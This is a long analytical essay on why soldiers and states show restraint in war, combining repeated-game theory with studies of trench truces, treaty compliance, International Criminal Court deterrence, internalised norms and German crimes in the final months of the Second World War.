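Gelman's reading fits a rifleman who gives away his position by firing. It fits less well for the gunner who could have shelled the ration road from a safe distance, since retaliation would have come later and fallen mostly on the infantry. Warning shots and threefold retaliation also suggest that soldiers tried to deter attacks. But when retaliation comes within minutes, fearing it differs little from avoiding immediate danger, so such cases are weak evidence that soldiers were thinking months ahead. Records of what units did just before they left a sector for good would help to decide between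 the two readings, because those units had a reason to shoot under Axelrod's payoffs but not under Gelman's.

Axelrod concedes that calculation does not explain everything. When a salvo interrupted one friendly exchange, a German from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet to apologize, said he hoped nobody was hurt, and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod sees moral regret in this, and thinks that long cooperation made the two sides care about each other. Raids had the opposite effect, because men felt obliged to avenge fallen comrades. The apology was also useful because the British learned who had fired and so had less reason to punish the infantry opposite.

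### Treaties and retaliation between states

Governments write down rules for war, but no world authority can make them comply. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), the political scientist James Morrow argues that such rules must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party follows them because it believes doing so is in its interest. He has tested this argument against the record of twentieth-century wars.

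In his short review *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, the legal scholar Eric Posner explains that retaliation can sustain a rule only if the harm from the enemy's response exceeds the temporary gain from breaking the rule while the enemy still follows it. A state that would be better off if both sides ignored a rule has no reason to fear that the enemy will ignore it too. For example, a country with many submarines and few surface warships may prefer unrestricted war at sea to a rule that makes submarines surface and warn merchant ships. In prisoner's dilemma terms, this country prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so no continuation probability is high enough to bring restraint. Cooperation that would benefit both sides can also break down if the rule is unclear and each side thinks the other has broken it.

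In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) tested whether states behave this way by comparing the conduct of opponents in the interstate wars of the twentieth century. He examined compliance separately for each side and each issue, including chemical weapons, prisoners of war and the treatment of civilians. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies also complied better when they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other states.

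Morrow argues that when both sides ratify a treaty, each learns what the other has accepted and what will count as a violation. Even without outside enforcement, this mutual promise matters because it makes retaliation easier to coordinate. The statistics are consistent with this but can't prove it, because states choose which treaties to ratify. Two governments that both intend to treat prisoners well may be more likely to ratify, and would perhaps have behaved similarly without a treaty. Opponents can also behave alike because they are fighting the same kind of war.

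Morrow extended the work in *Order within Anarchy* (2014), where joint ratification again strengthened both compliance and reciprocity. Compliance was worse on issues where individual soldiers had more opportunity to commit violations. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot someone who is trying to surrender, whereas a gas attack normally requires an order from the high command. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, less well with those on prisoners, and worst with those on civilians.

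Violations by individual soldiers make reciprocity noisy, because the enemy can see that a prisoner was killed but not that the killer disobeyed orders. Suppose that in each round, each army has a 5% chance of a serious violation by undisciplined soldiers. The chance that neither has one is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If both sides follow the unforgiving strategy from the earlier example, restraint will end after about ten rounds on average, even though neither government wanted it to. If each army's chance of a violation is 1%, restraint will last about fifty rounds on average. A more forgiving strategy would let restraint survive such violations, but it would also let a government pass off deliberate violations as the work of a few bad soldiers. An army that disciplines its soldiers gives the enemy a reason to believe that a violation was not policy.

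The treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows both the appeal of the argument and its limits. Germany had ratified the treaties that required states to give prisoners food, shelter, clothing and access to relief. But in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton notes that Germany treated prisoners from the western and eastern fronts very differently. Most British and American prisoners survived German captivity, while more than half of the Soviet prisoners died.

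Comparing two groups of prisoners held by the same government rules out some explanations, such as a general German contempt for treaties. The Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, so the contrast fits Morrow's emphasis on joint ratification. In 1941, the Soviet Union also held few German prisoners against whom it could retaliate. But Nazi leaders regarded the war in the east as a racial war of annihilation and had planned for mass starvation. They might well have killed Soviet prisoners in large numbers even if the Soviet Union had ratified the convention.

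Morrow also found that violations tend to come early in wars, unlike in the ten-round game, where both sides hold back until the end. An early violation may bring a larger military advantage, especially if it catches the enemy unprepared, and a government that never intended to comply has no reason to wait. The finding is compatible with reciprocity, since the injured side can then retaliate in kind for the rest of the war. But expecting a long future of dealings doesn't by itself prevent violations in the first months.

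The results for civilians are the most discouraging. In *Covenants without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than other states. The same was true of democracies that had joined the treaties and of wars in which both sides had joined. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, in counterinsurgencies, and when they sought to conquer territory. Valentino and colleagues conclude that governments target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

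Their disagreement with Morrow is narrower than it seems, because he measured compliance across several issues, whereas they counted deliberate civilian deaths, on the issue where he also found the worst compliance. Reciprocity is easy to arrange when each side holds the other's prisoners, but much harder when only one side can reach the other's towns or when the attacker cares little about its own civilians. The modern ban on many forms of reprisal adds a legal obstacle. The finding about long wars is harder to interpret, because governments seldom know at the start how long a war will last, and a longer war gives them more time to kill. The finding therefore may not contradict the idea that a longer future brings restraint.

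### Reputation with outsiders

Outsiders could in principle prevent betrayal in the last round of a war, because they remain after an enemy has collapsed. A government that breaks the rules might lose aid, alliances or trade, just as a known betrayer loses later partners. The threat works only if outsiders learn of the violation, care about it and have something to withhold.

Concern for reputation often fails to encourage restraint in war. An ally may overlook atrocities because it needs the government that commits them, and a country that breaks the rules of war may still be a reliable trading partner. Some governments also want a reputation for ruthlessness because it may frighten other opponents into giving in.

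The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons provide some of the best quantitative evidence on such audiences in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016). The Court, which began work in 2002, can try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Jo and Simmons distinguish fear of prosecution from what they call social deterrence, the fear of informal consequences such as losing aid or public support. Their data run from 1989 to 2011 and cover 264 rebel groups and 101 states that had experienced at least one civil war since 1945. They compared how many civilians government forces or rebels intentionally killed each year, using a dataset based on media reports.

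Governments that had joined the Court were expected to be more sensitive to outsiders, because membership sets a clear standard that others can hold them to. The results supported this. Member governments that received more foreign aid killed fewer civilians, while additional aid made little difference among non-members. Similarly, each additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer civilian deaths a year in member states, and with almost no change elsewhere.

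The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Governments in the sample killed an average of 34 civilians a year, excluding Rwanda in 1994. If each new organisation saved three to six lives, between six and eleven of them would reduce that average to zero. The aid data ended in 2004 and the counts of organisations in 2007, and Jo and Simmons filled gaps in their data with statistical estimates. A government may also join the Court, welcome human rights groups and stop killing civilians because it already wants to reform, although the result for these groups held after controlling for changes in civil liberties.

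Secessionist rebels offer another test because they need foreign recognition. Jo and Simmons expected those with enough control over their fighters to become more restrained once the Court existed, since they had a reason to please outsiders. The estimated effect was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant.

### Trials after the war

A state may lose a war and even cease to exist, but its generals usually survive. A court can therefore punish generals who no longer have reason to care about enemy retaliation or their state's reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a commander who defects in the last round gains 2 points. If a later conviction would take away 40 points, the threat outweighs the gain when the chance of conviction exceeds 2/40, or 5%. A commander who expects to die in the fighting, or to win and control the courts, will think conviction much less likely.

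Critics of the International Criminal Court doubt that it meets even a modest threshold for deterrence. It has no police force, depends on states to make arrests and can't impose the death penalty. When Jo and Simmons wrote, its prosecutor had indicted little more than 35 people. They reply that, according to research on ordinary crime, the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, and that even a small risk of punishment is an increase over the earlier impunity. Even an indicted leader who is never caught has fewer countries to take refuge in. Because the Court steps in only where national courts are unwilling or unable to act, governments also have a reason to strengthen their own laws.

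The table shows how many civilians governments and rebels would kill, according to the estimates, if they would otherwise have killed 100.

| Change | Governments | Rebels, original | Rebels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| State joins the Court | 53 | No clear effect | 171 |
| One more action by the Court each year | 57 | 83 | 89 |
| One-step improvement in national law | 61 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

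Actions are preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants, averaged over three years. The corrected column is calculated from the coefficients that Jo and Simmons (2017) published after another researcher found duplicate observations in their data on rebels. The results for governments did not change, but for rebels the effect of the Court's actions became only marginally significant, and membership in the Court was now associated with more killing. Jo and Simmons also note that the best predictors of killing by rebels were the rebels' military strength and the government's own behaviour, so the enemy's conduct seems to have mattered more than anything the Court did.

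The results for governments are impressive if the Court caused them, but states chose whether to join, and some may have joined because they were already becoming less violent. The effect remained when Jo and Simmons compared similar members and non-members and controlled for the type of government, civil war and killing by rebels, but they acknowledge that these methods can't account for unmeasured differences. The estimate for the Court's actions is also open to question because the number of actions in a given year was the same for every country, so another worldwide change over the same period could produce a similar pattern.

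Individual cases make deterrence plausible but don't show how common it is. Vicente Castaño, a paramilitary leader in Colombia, reportedly laid down his arms partly because he feared prosecution by the Court, and Colombia's two main rebel groups assessed that risk internally. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the M23 rebels publicly promised to respect the laws of war after the Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, another Congolese militia leader. Jo and Simmons see little effect in Sudan and Libya, although the Court had issued indictments in both.

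Researchers still disagree about whether international criminal law deters atrocities. In a review of the literature, Dancy (2024) distinguishes those who think it deters at least some, those who consider this highly unlikely, and those who think it may increase violence, for instance because leaders fight on to avoid trial. The main study counts deaths by calendar year, regardless of how close a war was to its end, so it can't show whether the prospect of a trial restrains people when the enemy no longer can.

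### Rivals who keep fighting

Repeated dealings are not enough to bring restraint, since a large number of wars have taken place within rivalries. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), identify 1,166 rivalries between pairs of states since 1816 and classify 63 of them, about 5%, as enduring. These include the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbours. Miller (2019) notes that India and Pakistan have fought four wars and have been in a militarised dispute for about 70% of their existence.

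Researchers who study rivalry argue that past crises lead states to see each other as threats, which makes new crises more likely. This is consistent with the theory of repeated games, in which constant defection by both sides is stable however likely the game is to continue. Two countries can learn from their shared past to expect the worst of each other, and each then has a reason to weaken the other while it can, because it expects to face it again.

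Researchers have usually identified rivals by their record of disputes, which leaves out neighbours who dealt with each other just as often but settled their differences peacefully. Rivalries therefore show that repeated dealings don't guarantee peace, but leave open whether they make it more likely. Rivalries also concern how often states threaten or fight each other, not how they fight, and two countries that go to war repeatedly can still show restraint, for example by feeding each other's prisoners.

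For repetition to produce restraint, violations must be observable. Take the earlier game against an opponent who never forgives, but suppose that this opponent discovers a violation only with probability q. The violator still gains 2 points now, but loses 2 in each of the d/(1 − d) expected later rounds only if the opponent finds out. Restraint is worthwhile when

2q × d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, or q ≥ (1 − d)/d.

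At d = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of discovery is enough to sustain restraint, while at d = 0.6 the chance must be at least two in three. A long future can therefore make up for poor monitoring, but neither side can enforce a rule if it never detects violations.

Patience matters in the same way, because two countries may face each other for centuries under leaders who look only a few months ahead. Suppose that a rivalry has a 95% chance of continuing after each round, but a leader who fears losing office gives the next round only 80% of the weight of the present one. The effective value of d is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the required chance of discovery rises from about 5% to 32%.

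Governments also need control over their own forces to deliver the restraint they promise, though control doesn't guarantee restraint. In the trenches, battalions wanted quiet and could discipline their men, but headquarters wanted to wear the enemy down and used its authority to order raids. Restraint therefore depends on whether the people who benefit from it also give the orders.

India and Pakistan have kept one agreement that meets these conditions unusually well. In 1988, they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every January. An attack on a listed reactor would be hard to hide or to blame on a disobedient soldier, and both countries expect to remain neighbours. But the risk of radioactive fallout and nuclear escalation would discourage such an attack even without an agreement, so reciprocity can't explain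 all of the two governments' restraint.

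## The case that restraint can hold without any expected return

Fear of retaliation, a bad reputation or a trial restrains people. If nobody is left to impose these consequences, a soldier has no reason to hold back, according to the theory of repeated games. But people also keep rules because they accept them, and that reason remains when the enemy collapses. Soldiers learn the rules in training, watch their comrades follow them, and may come to see breaking the rules as beneath them.

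The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and works with armies and rebel groups, commissioned a two-year study of where such restraint comes from. In the resulting report, *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), Terry and McQuinn distinguish three ways of adopting a norm. People may follow it only while punishment or reward makes it worthwhile, follow it to fit in with their group, or absorb it until it becomes part of who they are. Fitting in still depends on other people's reactions, but those people are comrades, who will usually still be there after the enemy has gone.

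### What acceptance changes in the last round

Suppose a player in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma has accepted restraint, so that defecting against a cooperator brings guilt worth 3 points. Against a cooperator in round 10, defecting then yields 5 − 3 = 2 points and cooperating yields 3, so the player cooperates even though no round follows. If both players are known to be like this, backward induction can't begin, because it depends on certain defection in the last round.

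The player's choice depends on how guilty they feel about defecting against an opponent who also defects. If the guilt is still 3 points, defecting against a defector yields 1 − 3 = −2 and cooperating yields 0, so the player cooperates whatever the opponent does. If the guilt shrinks to half a point, defecting yields 0.5, so the player defects against a defector. This second player accepts the rule only towards opponents who keep it too. Two such players can cooperate to the end, or can defect to the end if each expects the other to defect.

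A large enough gain can also outweigh a player's acceptance of a norm. If the gain from a last-round defection rises from 5 to 7, the guilty player earns 4 by defecting, and so defects. A norm that holds in a quiet week may therefore fail when a violation might save an army from defeat.

### Duties that bind whatever the enemy does

Governments have written into much of humanitarian law a duty of restraint that holds whether or not the enemy reciprocates. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach of a treaty by one party normally allows the others to suspend or end it. Paragraph 5 makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals. A country whose captured soldiers are being shot must still treat the prisoners it holds humanely.

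In their shared first article, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 commit states to respect the conventions, and ensure respect for them, "in all circumstances". According to the Lieber Institute's *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions*, this phrase gives aggressors and defenders the same duties and frees the rules "to some extent" from any requirement of reciprocity. Kalshoven, in *The Undertaking to Respect and Ensure Respect in All Circumstances*, asked whether it adds anything to the ordinary duty to keep treaties. Article 60(5) suggests that it could, since the ordinary duty can lapse when the other side commits a serious breach.

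Legally, a state owes these duties to every party to the conventions, not only to its enemy. According to the ILA Reporter, an international law site, the conventions also abolished the *si omnes* clause, under which a treaty applied in a war only if every country fighting in it had joined the treaty. Some reciprocity remains, because whether a treaty applies between two states can still depend on both having accepted it. But once it applies, the ICRC writes in its casebook, "there is no reciprocity in respect for treaties".

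The bans on reprisals bear most directly on repeated games. A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make the enemy stop its own violations. Where the law still allows reprisals, it sets strict conditions. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* lists conditions including that a government must authorise the reprisal and end it once the enemy complies. A lawful reprisal is thus close to tit for tat, which punishes and then returns to cooperation.

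States have gradually banned reprisals against most possible targets, and Rymarczyk (2025) traces these bans through the treaties. The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war, and the Fourth protects civilians in enemy hands and their property. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 adds the civilian population, cultural objects, the environment, infrastructure that people need to survive, and installations such as dams and nuclear plants. The United States, however, has persistently objected to a customary rule against reprisals on civilians.

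However, soldiers may not keep a duty just because it binds them regardless of the enemy's conduct. The drafters didn't rely on conscience alone, either. Dörmann and Serralvo conclude in *Common Article 1 to the Geneva Conventions and the obligation to prevent* that countries outside a war are legally obliged to act against violations by those fighting it. In principle, pressure from these countries replaces some of the retaliation that the law forbids.

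### The objection that one-sided rules can't work

Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the twentieth century, thought it impossible to imagine a war in which the rules bound one side and benefited only the other. Realists, who explain international relations by power and interest, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that if no world police force punishes violations, victims must do so themselves, and a law that forbids them to retaliate removes the only penalty an enemy has reason to fear.

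One-sided restraint may also reward the side that doesn't practice it. If fighters know that a careful enemy will spare their families whatever they do, they risk less by starting or prolonging a war. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the losses. An attacker can even base a strategy on the other side's compliance, for example by sheltering in places the enemy is forbidden to bomb.

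In *The End of Reciprocity* (2009), the legal scholar Mark Osiel asks how the United States should treat captured members of Al Qaeda, which rejected the laws of war altogether. He accepts that reciprocity is deeply embedded in international law and that, in its usual senses, it does not support restraint towards such an enemy. He also accepts the historical evidence, to which Morrow contributed, that armies almost never show restraint unless their opponents do.

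But tit for tat works only if the punished side recognises the reprisal as punishment. An enemy that treats every reprisal as a fresh wrong will answer with more violence, and Osiel sees no prospect of Al Qaeda taking part in tit for tat. The realist argument therefore shows why Al Qaeda would not return restraint, but not that abandoning restraint would make Al Qaeda behave better.

Osiel looks to the rare exceptions to the historical pattern for a reason to show restraint, and finds it in military honour. After the attacks of September 2001, the armed forces' senior lawyers argued for full adherence to the Geneva Conventions. They appealed to "who we are" and "what we stand for", which didn't depend on what Al Qaeda did.

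He finds an older example in George Washington. During the American Revolution, the British treated captives so badly that more Americans died in captivity than on the battlefield. Washington told the British commander that he intended to retaliate. Yet he ordered his officers to treat 221 British soldiers captured at Princeton "with humanity" and give them no reason to complain. Tit for tat would have meant mistreating them. But Washington may have acted out of caution rather than principle, since the British still held American prisoners and could have retaliated against them.

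Osiel's other argument, which he calls diffuse reciprocity, is closer to the theory of repeated games than his title suggests. The United States gains a great deal from an international legal system that other states trust, and it helps to sustain that system by following the rules even against an enemy who does not. No particular state has to return the favour at once. But a country at war must maintain relations with other states during the war and afterwards, so the argument still depends on the country having a future with them, even if it has none with the enemy. It would give little reason for restraint to a government that expects to fall within weeks.

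The American case also shows that people within one country may differ in how far they accept a rule. While the military lawyers defended the conventions, political leaders chose to read ambiguous law as permitting as much force as possible. More than half of Americans told pollsters they found convincing the argument that it was too risky for the country to rule out any method of getting information. The kind of honour Osiel describes may belong to a profession, and it restrains a state only if members of that profession have a say in the state's decisions.

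### What the Red Cross study found

Terry and McQuinn brought together research on four types of armed organisation, from strict hierarchies to village defence groups.

| Type | Groups studied | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State armies | Australian and Philippine armies | Surveys and interviews with 409 and 1,030 soldiers |
| Centralised rebels | FARC-EP and ELN, Colombia | National register of victims, 115 interviews |
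| Loose alliances | Ansar Dine and MUJAO, Mali | Speeches, documents, interviews |
| Community groups | Dinka and Nuer cattle keepers, South Sudan | Interviews, long-term fieldwork, songs |

In both armies, soldiers with more training in the laws of war were more likely to accept norms of restraint. They learned best from a mix of briefings, discussion, case studies and field exercises. Some evidence also links training to conduct. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American units whose officers had more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even after controlling for the officers' ability as combat leaders. These officers may still have differed in other ways, such as their reasons for choosing the more intensive training.

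Classroom acceptance of restraint proved fragile in one exercise. Instructors at Australia's Royal Military College deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts, and many went along. The cadets were shocked when they later heard anonymous recordings of themselves, and the college added ethical training under stress.

The researchers also tested what changes soldiers' minds by asking Australian soldiers whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some read only this scenario. Others also learned that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, that most of the unit considered it unethical, or both. Officers responded more than enlisted soldiers did, and the two pieces of information together moved them most. The Cove, an Australian Army website, calls the combination a tipping point,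 but four versions of a question can't locate a threshold.

The experiment also can't show whether soldiers accept that an attack is wrong or fear the consequences of carrying it out. A soldier who hears that an attack is unlawful learns that it is wrong and also that it could lead to a court martial. A soldier who ignores the opinion of comrades faces no legal penalty but may lose their respect. A version in which nobody would ever find out who gave the advice would have helped.

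When asked directly, soldiers in both armies said that punishment under their own country's law influenced them much more than punishment under international law, and that informal norms and "army values" influenced them even more. These answers are some evidence, but soldiers may prefer to say that they act from honour.

Comrades can weaken restraint too. Between 1971 and 2009, eleven formal investigations, including several parliamentary inquiries, looked into hazing and other abuse in the Australian military, and new cases kept appearing. Unit loyalty can lead soldiers to protect each other from the system meant to punish violations.

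Hierarchy had similarly mixed effects among the rebels, because discipline helps leaders impose either restraint or violence. The FARC-EP was more centralised than the ELN and controlled its fighters more closely, so its leaders ordered most of its violence. It was two to four times the size of the ELN at its height but committed seven times as many massacres of civilians and laid ten times as many landmines.

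In looser groups, restraint depended more on outsiders. Ansar Dine had close ties to the Tuareg communities of Kidal, and local Islamic judges supported its decision not to use corporal punishment there. MUJAO had weaker roots in Gao, sidelined the existing judges and introduced whippings and amputations. But Ansar Dine's restraint weakened outside Kidal and over time, and its behaviour changed sharply after French forces arrested alleged sympathisers. Its restraint looks more like concern for people it expected to keep living among than like an absorbed norm.

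Terry and McQuinn conclude that teaching soldiers to identify with the values behind the law "seems to be a more durable way" of promoting restraint than law alone. This departs from the ICRC's own 2004 study, which advised teaching the law as a matter of orders and discipline because moral values shift too easily. The new advice is plausible, but a survey taken at one point in time can't measure durability, including whether soldiers who speak of honour in barracks will still hold back when a war is nearly over.

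### Telling acceptance from fear

In April 2017, three armed forces fought over the town of Kodok in South Sudan and looted all of it except the hospital, whose wooden doors the ICRC had secured only with padlocks. The ICRC had asked contacts at various levels of each side's command to spare the hospital. The fighters may have done so because they respected hospitals, obeyed orders or feared the consequences. The ICRC later concluded that commanders had protected the building largely because they wanted the population to stay.

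Acceptance and fear usually lead to the same behaviour, so ordinary compliance is weak evidence for either. The following situations can distinguish them.

| Situation | Fear of the enemy's reply | Fear of courts or outsiders | Acceptance of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy too weak to reply | No restraint | Restraint if they may find out | Restraint |
| Final encounter with the enemy | No restraint | Restraint if they remain afterwards | Restraint |
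| Act that nobody will discover | No restraint | No restraint | Restraint |
| Enemy has already broken the rule | Retaliation | Restraint | Depends on whether acceptance is conditional |

A weak enemy or a final encounter removes only the fear of retaliation by the enemy, since a soldier who will never meet that enemy again may still face a court martial at home. The clearest test of restraint without expected return is an act that nobody discovers, but it is also the hardest to study because it leaves no record unless someone confesses. The closest substitute is cooperation in the known last round of an anonymous game. Some language models also cooperate in that round, though they may do so for reasons unrelated to accepting a rule.

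Kidnap victims in Colombia were powerless and held in remote places. Both rebel groups prohibited rape without exception. The politician Ingrid Betancourt, whom the FARC-EP held and treated harshly for six years, reported no case of it, and other former hostages who disliked the group said much the same. The guards' restraint did not come from fear of what the captives could do in return. The FARC-EP trained its members to see rape as contrary to who they were, but it also punished rape with death, and hostages could talk after their release, so the guards may have been afraid of their own commanders.

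In South Sudan, the Dinka and Nuer traditionally believed that breaking the codes of war brought dangerous spiritual pollution, which only religious ceremonies could remove. Fear of these consequences can restrain fighters even when there is no human witness or surviving enemy. It can also stop restraining them. Some Nuer fighters who had fought their own kin told researchers that they felt polluted beyond cleansing and saw no point in keeping the old rules. Much like a player in the last round, they had nothing left to lose, though their war was not ending.

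### Norms that grow out of reciprocity

Defenders of reciprocity can accept that some soldiers hold back with nothing to gain, but argue that they learned to do so when restraint still benefited them. The Saxon soldier in Axelrod's account, for example, apologised after a truce that had served both sides. A recruit may first obey a rule to avoid punishment, then to keep the respect of comrades, and finally out of habit, which could outlast the conditions that produced it.

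The cattle keepers' rules about women may have developed this way. Nuer raiders once spared women partly because they could marry them. When researchers interviewed fighters decades into South Sudan's wars, many expressed moral disgust at killing women and called women "universal" because they could move between families and clans. Dinka fighters also gave a practical reason, that a feud might never end without restraint.

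These norms did not survive every violation. In the 2005 and 2009 disputes between two Dinka groups, the Apuk and the Aguok, neither side killed women or children. In their conflict of 2016 and 2017, Aguok raiders killed two children, and women and children died in the rounds of revenge that followed. Many chiefs called for restraint, but a customary court failed to settle whether the killings were wrong. Elsewhere, leaders of Nuer fighters made violations easier by redefining the other side's women and children as "government". Soldiers in the Australian and Philippine armies also found it harder to accept the rules when the enemy kept breaking them.

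Such people resemble the player whose guilt shrinks when the opponent defects. They can show restraint without expecting anything in return, but only if the enemy has mostly kept the rules. If that is typical, how the war has been fought so far should matter more than whether it is about to end. Two armies that have spared each other's prisoners for years could go on doing so in the final week, while an army whose captured soldiers have been massacred might take revenge as soon as it is safe.

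## What happened to restraint in the last months of wars

If armies hold back only because they expect to face the same enemy again, restraint should collapse once one side is sure to lose. Fear of a trial should encourage restraint in anyone who expects to survive, and soldiers who have accepted the rules should keep following them. Germany in 1944 and 1945 is the main case for comparing these predictions. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, the record of the trial of the leading Nazis, General Alfred Jodl testified that Hitler and his advisers understood that their position was hopeless.

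Certain defeat resembles the last round of a game for only some of the people involved. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but Germans then lived for years under occupation by the armies they had fought, and millions of German soldiers became those armies' prisoners. The losing side also stays exposed to retaliation until the end, while the winning side has less to fear every week. A losing army therefore has good reason to keep the rules, unless its leaders don't care what happens to the country after they are gone. The table shows what a German defeat meant for the main groups.

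| | What defeat would end | What they could still fear or hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler | His power and probably his life | Very little |
| SS leaders | Their power | Capture and trial, or a deal with the Allies |
| Generals and ministers | Their posts | Trial, and the fate of their troops and country |
| Camp guards | Protection by the state | Survivors who could identify them |
| Allied governments | German retaliation | Occupation, voters at home, their own reputation |

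### The death marches

Historians use the German word *Endphaseverbrechen*, "crimes of the final phase", for the killings that the Nazi regime and its supporters committed as it collapsed. The largest group of victims was concentration camp prisoners, whom the SS marched away from the advancing Allies. Evans (2011), in *The Death Marches*, a review of Daniel Blatman's book of the same name, puts the number of camp prisoners at 715,000. Between a third and a half of them, roughly 240,000 to 360,000 people, were dead by the end of the war. At least 250,000 died in the evacuations alone, so the total must be above the low end of that range.

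In January and February 1945 the SS forced more than 150,000 people out of Auschwitz, Gross-Rosen and Stutthof, according to Birkbeck, a London university that runs an online history of the camps. The evacuations continued on the orders of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, even after SS leaders knew that they had lost the war. Some prisoners travelled in unheated cattle trucks, but most walked. Guards shot stragglers or beat them to death, and many others starved or froze. Those who reached another camp often died there. Bergen-Belsen held 15,000 people at the end of 1944. When British troops arrived on 15 April, it held 44,000, had no water or supplies, and was in the middle of a typhus epidemic.

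Himmler hoped to keep using the prisoners' labour, and the SS feared uprisings near the front. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Death Marches* explains that the SS also wanted to keep prisoners out of Allied hands, and Blatman told The Washington Times (2007) that the Nazis emptied camps and destroyed records partly to hide their crimes. Some of this concealment began earlier. Holocaust.cz's *The collapse of Nazi Germany* dates the removal of evidence at Treblinka, Sobibor and Belzec to 1943.

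The prospect of a trial can restrain people who have committed no crimes, but it can also give the guilty a reason to kill witnesses. Suppose that conviction carries a penalty of 40 points, as in the earlier example of the commander, and that a guard who has already killed faces a 50% chance of conviction. If shooting a witness lowers the chance to 40%, the expected punishment falls from 20 points to 16. The extra murder adds nothing to the sentence if the guard would hang anyway.

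Guards were largely free to act on such calculations. In *Les marches de la mort et la phase finale du génocide nazi*, Blatman finds no central plan to exterminate the marchers. He writes that Himmler's instructions were incoherent and that escorts decided for themselves when to kill, weighing usefulness, efficiency and opportunity. More individuals held this power, he writes, than at any earlier stage of the genocide. Some ordinary civilians joined in the killing or hunted down escapers, while a few fed or hid them. On 3 May, with Soviet troops hours away, SS men shot 25 sick prisoners in a barn near Zapel in northern Germany, where local farmers had been bringing them food.

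Tens of thousands of American and British prisoners of war were marching too, often along the same roads. Guards did not massacre them, and the great majority survived. According to Evans, Blatman's explanation is that guards saw the camp prisoners, but not the captured soldiers, as racially inferior and dangerous. Reciprocity would produce the same contrast, because Britain and the United States held hundreds of thousands of German prisoners. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that all restraint disappears when a war is lost.

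The death marches are a poor test of whether restraint collapses, because the SS had shown these victims almost none before and had been working them to death for years. A better test would use a rule that Germany had mostly kept until the last winter. Two good candidates are its treatment of western prisoners of war and its avoidance of gas in battle.

### Deserters, political prisoners and hostages

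The regime also killed Germans and Austrians in these months. At Stein prison in Austria, the director began releasing inmates in April 1945 as the Red Army approached. Soldiers, SS men, police and militia then killed between 400 and 500 people in and around the town, many of them political prisoners. They also shot the director. Reciprocity between enemies does little to explain such murders, since the victims belonged to no army that could retaliate. Officials who feared that their own side would give up had a reason to make an example of anyone who acted as if the war were over.

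On 13 May, five days after the surrender, captured German officers under Canadian guard in Amsterdam held a court martial and condemned two deserters, Bruno Dorfer and Rainer Beck. A firing squad of German prisoners shot them. Punishing desertion could no longer help Germany fight, so the officers seem to have been following a habit of military discipline. Norms that people have absorbed, whether humane or brutal, can persist after a war ends.

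Himmler tried to trade some of his captives while others were dying on forced marches. In February 1945 he let about 1,200 Jews leave the Theresienstadt ghetto for Switzerland, and in the spring he allowed the Swedish Red Cross to collect prisoners from the camps. Estimates of how many the Swedes brought out range from about 15,000 to more than 20,000. Himmler hoped for a separate peace with the western Allies and a future for himself. The captives were useful to him in this way only because he expected to deal with the Allies after the defeat, so looking beyond the end of the war did save lives. But it saved only captives he thought he could use as bargaining chips, and the marches continued. The Allies refused to negotiate with him, and he killed himself in British custody on 23 May.

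### The plan to leave the Geneva Convention

In February 1945, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, urged Hitler to withdraw from the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war. In Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*, Speer, the armaments minister, testifies that the proposal followed the Allied bombing of Dresden but that Goebbels was using the raid as an excuse. Goebbels and Robert Ley, who ran the Nazi labour organisation, had wanted since the autumn to intensify the war in every possible way. Speer had heard from Goebbels's deputy that Hitler approved the plan and that the military leaders stopped it.

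The surviving records support the part about the military leaders but offer little evidence that they acted on principle. According to summaries of the Nuremberg judgment on PHDN, a French history website, Jodl told Hitler on 21 February that the disadvantages of leaving the Convention outweighed the advantages, and that it did not interfere with the conduct of the war. He later claimed that Hitler would consider only this kind of argument. Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, had reached the same conclusion a day earlier, but the meeting notes add that it would be better to take the necessary measures "without warning" and "at all costs to save face with the outer world".

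Dönitz told the court that he had meant disciplinary measures against German troops, but the judges did not believe him. The prosecution argued that he wanted Germany to keep the Convention formally in place and break it at will. If so, his concern for Germany's reputation led him to favour secrecy over compliance.

His defence also said that Hitler was interested in the plan because he wanted to carry out reprisals against captured Allied soldiers for the air raids and to stop German troops from surrendering in large groups to the British and Americans. A German soldier in the west could expect to survive captivity, partly because of the Convention. Without that protection, surrender would no longer have looked better than fighting on. If this explanation is true, Hitler was trying to turn the war into a last round for soldiers who could otherwise expect to survive it.

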